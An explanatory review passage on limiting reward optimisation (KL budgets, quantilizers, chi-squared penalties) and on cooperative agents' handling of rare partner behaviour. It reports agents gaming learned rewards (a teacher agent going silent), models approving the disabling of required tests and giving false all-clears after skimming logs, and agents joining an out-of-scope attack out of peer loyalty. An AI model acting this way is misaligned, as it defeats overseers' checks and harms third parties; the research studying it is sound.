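|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

If true usefulness is light-tailed, a policy this close to the anchor is hardly more useful than the anchor, so almost all of the extra reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

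The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training with a fixed penalty. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which score language models' answers, and found the scores consistent with light tails. They then searched for strings of text that one of the models would score too highly. Using the best string 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search every string, and future reward models may behave differently.

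Light-tailed errors are not enough by themselves. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes the agent ever more useful if errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit. But if the reward model makes large errors only on mediocre answers and scores very good and very bad ones perfectly, the highest scores go to mediocre answers that it greatly overrates. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this general kind between errors and usefulness explains why heavy optimisation of learned rewards made language models worse in earlier experiments.

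Bounding the reward prevents unlimited inflation, and the scores in Hanabi and Diplomacy are already bounded. But a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so it would have no incentive to avoid the ruinous one. Bounding the reward also doesn't limit harm that the reward doesn't measure.

### Anchor policies in unfamiliar situations

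The quantilizer's cap and the KL budget both limit the agent relative to the anchor policy, which is usually a learned model of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even when the agent is close to the model and the model is close to people, the KL divergence between the agent and people can be infinite.

Suppose people never commit a certain act but a clone gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence from people to the clone, which cloning minimises, is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the clone exactly incurs no penalty for diverging from it, yet commits the act 1% of the time. If the agent is allowed to diverge from the clone by 1 nat, it could commit the act 36% of the time. A quantilizer has the same problem, since at q = 0.01 it could commit the act every time.

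A clone is most likely to make this kind of error in situations that the records don't cover. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the recorded behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs and then switches to maximising reward. Both programs fit the data equally well until that event, so if the switch took 20 extra bits of code, the second would have about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent could then follow the reward-maximising behaviour after the event while diverging from the imitator by a total of about 14 nats (20 × log 2), however long it went on and however carefully the recorded people had behaved.

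More data hardly helps, because it only rules out switches triggered by events that have already happened, and there is nearly always another simple event that hasn't happened yet. The theorem assumes an imitator that no computer could run and an agent that plans extremely well. Its result is dangerous only where near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and an agent anchored to Mixtral played a teacher who earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing back. The first few silences used up much of the allowed divergence.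 After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence.

With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 still judged Mixtral's own teaching better than that agent's in 85% of comparisons. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave this way. The agent was therefore probably further from human behaviour than its distance from Mixtral suggested. The experiment shows that an agent can adopt simple, repetitive behaviour while staying close to a learned anchor. It doesn't show that such behaviour will be dangerous, since the silent teacher was only useless.

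As a repair, Cohen and colleagues propose an anchor that asks for help when it is uncertain. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose two models of a driver disagree about a strange junction:

| | Brake | Swerve left | Swerve right | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | – |
| Second model | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | – |
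| Cautious anchor | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

If the set includes a correct model of the person, the cautious anchor never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent within 1 nat of this anchor is then also within 1 nat of the person, so it never takes an action the person would never take. Its requests for help also become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an anchor at scale, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a handful of models where a catastrophe is possible. A car about to reach the junction also has no time to ask for help. Even a perfect version would only restore the KL budget's ordinary guarantee, which still lets the agent take an action with a probability of up to 9.5% when people take it one time in a million.

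### Penalising large departures more heavily

Another repair is to replace KL divergence with a measure that reacts more strongly when an action becomes far more likely. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · (π(a)/τ(a)) − 1

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio π/τ, while KL divergence averages its logarithm. An act that becomes a million times as likely counts as a million in the chi-squared average but only as 13.8 in the KL average. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of at most 99. Under that limit, the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster can reach about 1%, compared with 38% under the equivalent KL limit and 0.01% under the quantilizer's cap.

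Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a further reason to use it. Suppose the reward the agent optimises has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations that the anchor policy visits. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in measured reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

where χ² compares the situations and actions that the two policies visit. If r is 0.9 and χ² is 1, a gain of more than 0.44 standard deviations in the measured reward guarantees that the true reward has also improved. At a χ² of 99, the threshold is 4.3 standard deviations. The guarantee covers average reward, so an agent can meet it and still cause a rare disaster if its other gains are large enough.

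Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, place all these measures in one family, the Rényi divergences. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is a function of chi-squared, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, they prove that a limit on any order above 1 keeps the increase in reward finite, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. The best policy under order α is

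π(a) ∝ τ(a) · (Q(a) − t)^(1/(α − 1)) for actions worth more than a threshold t

and zero for the rest. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero, and the policy becomes a quantilizer.

In their experiments, higher orders also kept the training reward closer to the scores of a stronger reward model that the agent had not trained on. Ordinary reward models seemed to have light tails, so the researchers made the tails heavy in one set of tests and attacked the reward model in another. The results support the theory but don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary training.

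An agent can approximate a quantilizer by drawing n actions from the anchor and taking the one with the highest estimated value. It can only take an act that it draws, so an act with probability ε under the anchor is taken with probability at most nε. With 100 draws, the probability of taking a one-in-a-million act stays below one in 10,000. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on an AI safety forum, objects that this adds little to the underlying model, because whatever makes the agent more capable also makes it more dangerous. A reply to the post says that the aim is to be safer than an ordinary optimiser, not safer than the model itself, and that an unsafe anchor is the bigger problem.

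Total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, is worse than KL divergence because a limit of 0.1 allows an agent to give a tenth of its probability to an act that people never commit. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how language models lose variety during training, finds that two other alternatives, KL(τ‖π) and the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, are also vulnerable to excessive rewards.

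Designers can also correct the reward rather than the penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained to avoid overrating answers. Removing the KL penalty made the language model much worse with an ordinary reward model, but better with the pessimistic one. Pessimistic training protects against the errors it covers, while a cap on each action also limits errors that nobody has foreseen.

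### Long sequences of actions

A cap on each decision can fail over a sequence of decisions. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, each of which people take one time in a hundred, so that they complete the sequence one time in a million. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 separately at each step can take all three with certainty. Even with q = 0.5, twenty steps can raise a one-in-a-million sequence to a certainty, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Applying q = 0.01 once to complete plans would keep the probability to at most one in 10,000, but the agent would then need a distribution over everything people might do over the whole task.

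The risk of an extreme act also grows with repetition. An agent with a one in 10,000 chance of taking the act at each decision has a 63% chance of taking it at least once in 10,000 decisions. For a person who does it one time in a million, the chance over the same number of decisions is 1%. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor had already found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

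Two later proposals extend the idea to many steps. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that can stay in any situation it chooses. The agent visits them all, picks one at random from those with high observed rewards, and stays there. It does well on average if only a small fraction of situations have falsely high rewards. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm that is about as difficult as ordinary planning, but it has to assume that hidden costs at different times are independent.

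KL divergence adds up over steps. A penalty that holds an agent to 0.1 nats per decision allows 10 nats over 100 decisions, enough to raise a one-in-a-million outcome to 76%. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the total. When they made the teaching episodes longer without increasing the total budget, the share of the conversation made up of silent replies did not fall, and with a budget of 20 nats it rose.

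Small changes in actions can also lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls a simulated diabetes patient's insulin. The reward overemphasises the cost of insulin, so the agent gives slightly less at each dose than the anchor policy would. Every dose looks normal, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise the agent for reaching different situations from the anchor policy, as well as for acting differently. The table shows the true reward on three tasks, where higher (less negative) is better.

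| Penalty | Insulin (thousands) | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 |
| KL on situations and actions | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| Anchor policy alone | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |

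For insulin and the pandemic, most of the improvement came from including situations, and the choice of divergence mattered less. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best penalty strength for each method using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't normally know.

Penalising situations is harder than penalising actions, because an agent can't directly calculate how often it or the anchor policy will reach each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues train a separate network to estimate the ratio of these two frequencies from examples of both policies' behaviour. This works for situations the anchor policy often reaches. If the anchor policy reaches a situation only once in a million steps, the network will usually have no example of it, and its estimate will be unreliable. The anchor policy itself may also be wrong about such situations. *The Pitfalls of Imitation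 Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that on some tasks, even stable ones, a clone's error when it acts can be exponentially larger than its error in training.

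## Typical behaviour or rare actions: which a cooperative agent most needs to predict

Limits on the agent's own behaviour don't help when the rare action comes from its partner. A player may leave the keyboard mid-game, or a pedestrian may run into the road, and a model trained on records of human behaviour will have few examples of either. Data and researchers' time are limited, so effort spent predicting such actions leaves less for predicting typical behaviour.

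### The arithmetic of a wrong prediction

Suppose a partner takes some action on 60% of decisions, and the agent loses 2 points each time because it expected something else. The average loss is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 points per decision. If the partner takes another action 0.1% of the time, failing to predict it leads to the same average loss only if the agent loses 1,200 points each time. No partner's action could cause a loss that large in *Overcooked*, where a soup earns 20 points, but a driver's action could. If a point stands for a second's delay, 1,200 points is 20 minutes, and a serious crash is far worse.

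Frequent actions are also much easier to learn about. If people take an action 60% of the time, a hundred decisions are enough to estimate its rate to within about ten percentage points. If they take it 0.1% of the time, it takes about 3,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and roughly 16,000 to estimate its rate to within 50% of its true value.

A partner who shares the agent's reward has no reason to search for the agent's weak points, and runs into them only as often as ordinary play leads there. By contrast, a chess opponent who discovers that an engine misplays one rare position will steer toward it in every game, so the position stops being rare.

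Preparing for every possible partner can even make coordination worse. In the dinner example from the introduction, an agent that knows people go to Fabio's will meet them every time, but one that must do equally well with every possible partner can do no better than toss a coin.

The case for predicting typical behaviour is strongest when the agent's first few wrong predictions do little harm. Paul Christiano's post *Low Stakes Alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if no handful of decisions matters much, so that only the system's average behaviour counts, over a period long enough to collect more data and retrain it. Christiano uses this condition to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of robustness. Using it this way does not imply that most real situations meet it.

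### When averages mislead

A driver, a surgeon or a system that controls a power station can't wait for a disaster to learn from. Rare events also happen regularly when a system is widely used. An event that happens once in 10,000 games has only a 3% chance of appearing in a study of 300 games, but it will happen about 100 times in a million games.

People may take a rare action more or less often once an agent is present. In *Diplomacy*, people lied to Cicero more often than to one another, so a model trained only on games between people would have predicted too few lies. Pedestrians who learn that a certain kind of car always stops for them may step out in front of it more often.

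How precisely an agent must know the rate of an action depends on the precautions it can take. If a precaution takes away c points and prevents a loss of H points, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above c/H. For a precaution that takes away 1 point and prevents a loss of 10,000, the threshold is one in 10,000. Suppose an action has a probability of one in a thousand, but the agent estimates one in a million. It will skip the precaution, saving 1 point per decision but losing 10 on average. If the agent instead estimates one in a hundred when the true probability is one in a million, it will give up 1 point every time to avoid an average loss of 0.01.

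Underestimating rare actions has little effect on the usual measures of a human model. If people take an action 0.1% of the time and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the average cross-entropy loss rises by about 0.006 nats. Giving a 60% action a probability of 50% adds about 0.020 nats. The mistake about the rare action doesn't change prediction accuracy at all, because the model's most likely action stays the same.

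Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, make the case for predicting rare events in driving. They warn that a car will be too cautious if it overestimates dangerous behaviour and will fail unexpectedly if it underestimates it. They also explain why adding data improves a network so slowly. A network learns by estimating, from a sample of scenes, which way to adjust its parameters. Suppose that only a share ρ of scenes are critical and that the adjustments from the rest average to zero. The ordinary scenes then add noise but no information. If individual adjustments are about as large in both kinds of scene, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the network ignored the ordinary scenes. When one scene in a million is critical, training on all scenes would need about a million times as many samples for the same precision.

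One remedy is to train only on critical scenes, but someone has to decide which scenes are critical. Liu and Feng say crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs near misses to learn how to avoid a crash. GIGAFLOW applies a similar idea by discarding uneventful driving.

Their description of the industry is out of date. In 2022 they judged self-driving cars significantly less safe than human drivers, but Waymo now says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than people (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). That is the company's own figure, and it doesn't separate the benefit of predicting people's rare actions from that of reacting quickly or driving cautiously.

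### Absent, stubborn and random partners

The most direct test of how cooperative agents handle unusual partners comes from the cooking game *Overcooked*. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) first tried to measure robustness in games with real people, but people's play varied so much that the test would have needed a huge sample. An artificial adversary was also unsuitable, because it could stop the team from scoring by standing in front of the serving counter.

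They turned instead to the unit test, which programmers use to check that a program gives the right answer on one chosen input. Each test put the agent in a situation where the right response would be obvious to a person with time to think. There were ten set-ups in three groups:

- In the state tests, something about the kitchen is unusual. A finished soup or a needed ingredient is lying on a counter, the agent is holding the wrong object or standing in an unlikely place, or the counters hold an odd number of objects.
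- In the partner tests, the partner blocks a dispenser that the agent needs, carries the same object as the agent but is closer to using it, or stubbornly tries to walk through the agent to deliver a soup.
- In the memory tests, the partner stands still, as if the player had left the keyboard, or moves at random. The agent can recognise this only by remembering earlier steps, and must then take over the partner's work.

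Knott and colleagues built each set-up with several starting positions and ran the agent 50 times from each. They used four new kitchens, with about 30 recorded human games for each. For comparison, they measured the agents' average reward with 20 artificial partners that the agents had not trained with.

They tried three remedies. The first was a better human model, a hand-written planner that picks its next task and a route to it. Its settings control how far ahead it looks, how often it pauses and whether it gives way, and it behaves sensibly even in situations missing from the recorded data. The second was to train agents with a population of human models instead of one, and the third was to start some training games from situations taken from human play.

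| Change in training | Effect on unit tests | Effect on average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from situations in human games | Higher scores in nearly every comparison | None when training with clones, lower with planners |
| One planner instead of one clone | Better on state tests, but not when starts were also varied | Almost none |
| 20 clones instead of one | Higher | Higher |
| 20 planners instead of one | None, or lower | None, or lower |
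| 10 clones and 10 planners instead of 20 clones | About the same | Higher |

No trained agent scored above 65%. Average reward would have been a misleading guide to several changes. Anyone relying on it would have left out the varied starts, which did the most for robustness, and would have seen the mixed population as a clear improvement. That improvement came entirely from one kitchen and was measured with partners that were themselves a mixture of clones and planners.

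The human models' test results differed even more sharply. The best clones passed 21% of state tests, 45% of partner tests and 29% of memory tests. Planners fitted to the same kind of human data passed 81%, 74% and 53%, but the two models' average rewards were only 8% apart, at 71.8 and 77.7. A person would presumably pass most of these tests, so a clone that predicts ordinary play can still be very poor at predicting what people do when something odd happens. The clones nevertheless tended to be better training partners than the planners. Knott and colleagues suggest this may be because a population of planners was so varied that the agent struggled to learn.

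The test scores can't be converted directly into harm, because the suite gives unusual situations equal weight regardless of how often they occur or how much damage a failure would do. Suppose varied starts lower the ordinary score by 5 points a game but reduce the chance of failing an unusual situation from 60% to 40%. If such a situation arises in one game in ten, the change is worthwhile only if each failure loses more than 250 points. That is a large loss in *Overcooked*, but a failure in a hospital could easily do more harm. Results also varied between kitchens, no people took part in the tests, and even a perfect score would not have ruled out failures in situations that nobody had thought to test.

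Studies with human participants, such as Zhang and colleagues (2026), still rely mostly on average scores and participants' ratings, and neither would show how an agent treats a partner who walks away.

### Difficult users and teammates since 2025

Developers have begun to run similar tests on language models. The simulated users that normally test customer-service agents cooperate more than real users do, which *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) added four kinds of difficult behaviour to simulated users but ensured that they still supplied everything the agent needed. They tested five models on τ-bench and on a set of travel and restaurant booking tasks.

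| User's behaviour | Example | Average fall in success rate, relative to cooperative users |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for something unavailable | Wants a window seat when the booking system can't reserve one | 12% |
| Goes off topic | Asks where to travel, and complains if the agent ignores the question | 29% |
| Loses patience | Becomes angry after a delay or a failed booking | 11% |
| Writes incomplete messages | Sends half a sentence | 18% |

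Combining difficult user behaviours lowered success more than the separate results would suggest. GPT-4.1-mini, the most robust model, succeeded in 92.7% of booking tasks with cooperative users, 89.3% with users who went off topic and 88.2% with users who wrote incomplete messages. With users who did both, it succeeded in 76.1%. A developer who tests each behaviour separately would miss most of that drop.

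Shim and colleagues found that training an agent with difficult users helped without making it worse for ordinary ones. A small model trained only on cooperative conversations succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative users and 61.2% of users who asked for something unavailable. Adding difficult users to its training raised those rates to 93.5% and 85.7%, so the trade-off that Knott and colleagues found does not always occur. But impatience and half-written messages are common among real customers, so part of this gain comes from a better model of typical behaviour.

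*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in small teams on tasks that the models could solve alone. One teammate followed a script and the others were language models. Scores fell by 20 to 47 points when the scripted teammate stopped behaving well, for example by getting upset and withdrawing or by pressing for an unsafe shortcut.

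In at least 46% of 5,415 failed runs, the model had recognised the problem before it failed. The share was only 12% to 20% in tasks where models had to notice that a colleague needed help, ask for a missing fact or find out why someone had gone quiet, but 63% to 88% in tasks that involved unsafe requests, misconduct or conflict. Better prediction of people might help with the first group of tasks, but in the second the models mostly failed to act on problems they had recognised.

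Tests with larger teams revealed failures that tests of single encounters had missed. Claude Opus 5.5 approved a teammate's request to disable a required test in 22% of runs, and in 43% to 48% when at least three others supported the request. When Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had to check colleagues' logs for misconduct, they never gave a false all-clear in teams of up to four. With sixteen teammates, they gave one in 74% of runs, after opening only some of the logs.

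A habit of helping teammates is almost always useful, but it can be harmful in rare cases. Wu and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they had recognised that the attack was out of scope. METR, which evaluates AI systems, attributed this partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

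Failing a test doesn't always lower the joint score much, though. The strongest models fully passed only 14% of the conflict tests. They usually failed by giving in to a pushy teammate, but the deals they accepted still achieved 95% of the best possible joint score.

### Which errors in a human model do the most harm?

An agent may also use its human model to work out what a person wants, which is called reward inference. The agent looks for the goals that best explain the person's actions, so it needs a model of how people turn goals into actions. The usual model is noisy rationality, in which people take better actions more often than worse ones. This model is wrong to some degree, because real people are also short-sighted and overestimate their control over events.

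Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in a model of human behaviour can make an agent badly wrong about what a person wants, if the error affects particular actions. In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown quantity θ determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. Suppose that people with θ near zero normally prefer low numbers, but about one time in a thousand choose a number within a trillionth of 0.9. A model that leaves out this quirk has a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats from their actual behaviour. But when an agent using that model sees one of those rare choices, it infers that the person prefers high numbers, when they almost certainly prefer low ones.

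The rare action does so much harm here because the agent treats it as strong evidence. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, since the quirk has to fall on precisely the actions that the agent happened to observe. Under a further assumption, they prove that

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) · KL(human‖model)

where the divergence is averaged over the situations the person visits. The assumption is called strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, it means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person switch away from it. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't start choosing vanilla because the chocolate has improved.

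Behavioural cloning minimises the same divergence, so halving a clone's divergence from people also halves the bound on the reward error. Missing an action that people take 0.1% of the time adds only about 0.006 nats to the divergence and, unless c is very small, can't distort the inferred reward much. This supports concentrating on typical behaviour when the aim is to learn what people want, but doing so doesn't protect the agent when the rare action is dangerous. The bound also covers only the reward, and the researchers note that in some environments a small error in the reward causes a large loss when the agent acts on it.

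Their experiments agree with the bound. In grid mazes and a game of landing a spacecraft, simulated people underestimated risks, didn't look far enough ahead or were still learning, and smaller errors in the human model led to smaller errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten real people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the human model came closer to this behaviour, the inferred reward steadily improved. However, the comparison used a model cloned from the ten players' behaviour as the "true" human, so it couldn't detect the effect of any rare behaviour the clone missed.

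In a 2023 talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Anca Dragan said that the assumption behind the bound is "probably" not true of people, "but almost", and that better human models will therefore probably lead to better reward models. Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. Their analysis in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* suggests that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

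Some of the most damaging errors concern ordinary habits. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that using the wrong model of people's irrationality hurt reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a walker who looks only a few steps ahead may go to a small reward nearby because a larger one is out of sight. An agent that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the walker doesn't much want the larger reward, and it will repeat the mistake with everyone who plans this way.

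An agent can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work showing that this mistake can be catastrophic. If the lift is broken and the agent doesn't know, it may infer that everyone in the building likes climbing stairs. More precise data on how often people climb the stairs would only make the agent more confident in the wrong conclusion, so it needs to find out about the lift.

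### What the seven cases measured

The table gives one representative result for each case.

| Case | Human data | Method | Tested with | Typical result | Evidence on rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Overcooked* | About 16 games for most kitchens | Best response to a clone | 60 people | Beat self-trained agents overall | In later tests, no trained agent passed more than 65% |
| Chess and Go | Millions of chess games | Clones, sometimes with search | Recorded moves, and opponents online | Up to 57% of chess moves predicted | Blunder rate under time pressure within 0.2 points of people's |
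| *Diplomacy* without talk | 46,000 games | Self-play with an anchor | 62 people | 27% average score, against an equal share of 14.3% | Indirect: the claim that clones blunder too often is untested |
| *Diplomacy* with talk | 125,261 games | Search with an anchor, and a language model | 82 people | Second of 19 regular players | Counts of lies and broken promises |
| Hanabi | 240,000 games | Best response that prefers human actions | 56 people, then experts | 17.2 points with strangers | Records of expert games seem to leave out lost games |
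| Driving | 30 minutes of driving for the anchor | Self-play with an anchor | Simulated traffic | At-fault collisions in 0.7% of scenes | Severe crashes fell from about 50 to one |
| Language models as people | Real users' messages | Assistant trained with a simulated user | 283 people | Beat the untrained assistant 58% of the time | Simulated populations often leave out the extremes |

The results on typical behaviour come mostly from real people, while much of the evidence on rare behaviour is indirect. The driving result concerns the agent's own crashes, which are little evidence of whether it can predict a reckless driver. The chess result does measure people's mistakes, but blunders are not rare under severe time pressure, when people make them on more than one move in ten. Only the *Overcooked* tests were designed to pair a cooperative agent with strange partners, and those partners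 were artificial.

### Predicting the typical and noticing departures

Most projects in the table favour typical behaviour, since they train on ordinary records and report averages. Hong and colleagues give the clearest theoretical reason to expect better overall models to help, while Liu and Feng put the most weight on rare events. The two emphases are compatible, and Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan worked on both the 2019 study that trained agents with clones and the 2021 unit tests that showed what average rewards leave out.

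A middle position is to predict typical behaviour well, watch for departures from it, and act cautiously when one appears. Nobody has tested this whole approach with people, but parts of it exist. Cohen and colleagues' cautious anchor asks for help when its models of a person make conflicting predictions, and the memory tests in *Overcooked* check whether an agent notices that its partner has gone.

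To notice unusual behaviour, an agent must know what is normal. People in *Overcooked* wait on about 55% of steps. If each wait were independent of the last, an ordinary player would wait ten times in a row, or for a second and a half, only 0.25% of the time. If one partner in a hundred has left the keyboard, a partner who has waited that long has about an 80% chance of being absent. People pause in runs, so a real agent would need longer to be this confident. An agent that wrongly believed people wait on only 20% of steps would think a partner was probably absent after three waits. Ordinary players wait three times in a row about one time in six, so this agent would keep taking over from people who were about to move.

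Most alarms will be false because the event is rare, as with predictions of blunders in chess. If a detector catches 99% of the actions that occur in 0.1% of decisions and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary decisions, only about one alarm in eleven is real. This is acceptable if precautions sacrifice little. Suppose each surprise loses 1,200 points, as in the first example, and sacrificing 1 point as a precaution prevents the loss. Taking the precaution on every decision sacrifices 1 point per decision and saves an average of 1.2. Taking it only after an alarm sacrifices about 0.01 points per decision and saves 1.19.

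The calculation holds only if the alarm comes before the harm and the agent then does the right thing. Wu and colleagues' results cast doubt on the second condition, since their models often recognised a problem and gave in anyway. The first condition fails whenever a single action does all the damage. A child who runs out from behind a parked van gives no earlier sign of unusual behaviour, so the car must already be going slowly. A rough estimate of how often someone runs out on such a street is enough to decide whether the risk justifies losing a few seconds. The car doesn't have to predict which child or which van, and the lower speed also helps if a dog runs out or a driver opens a door.
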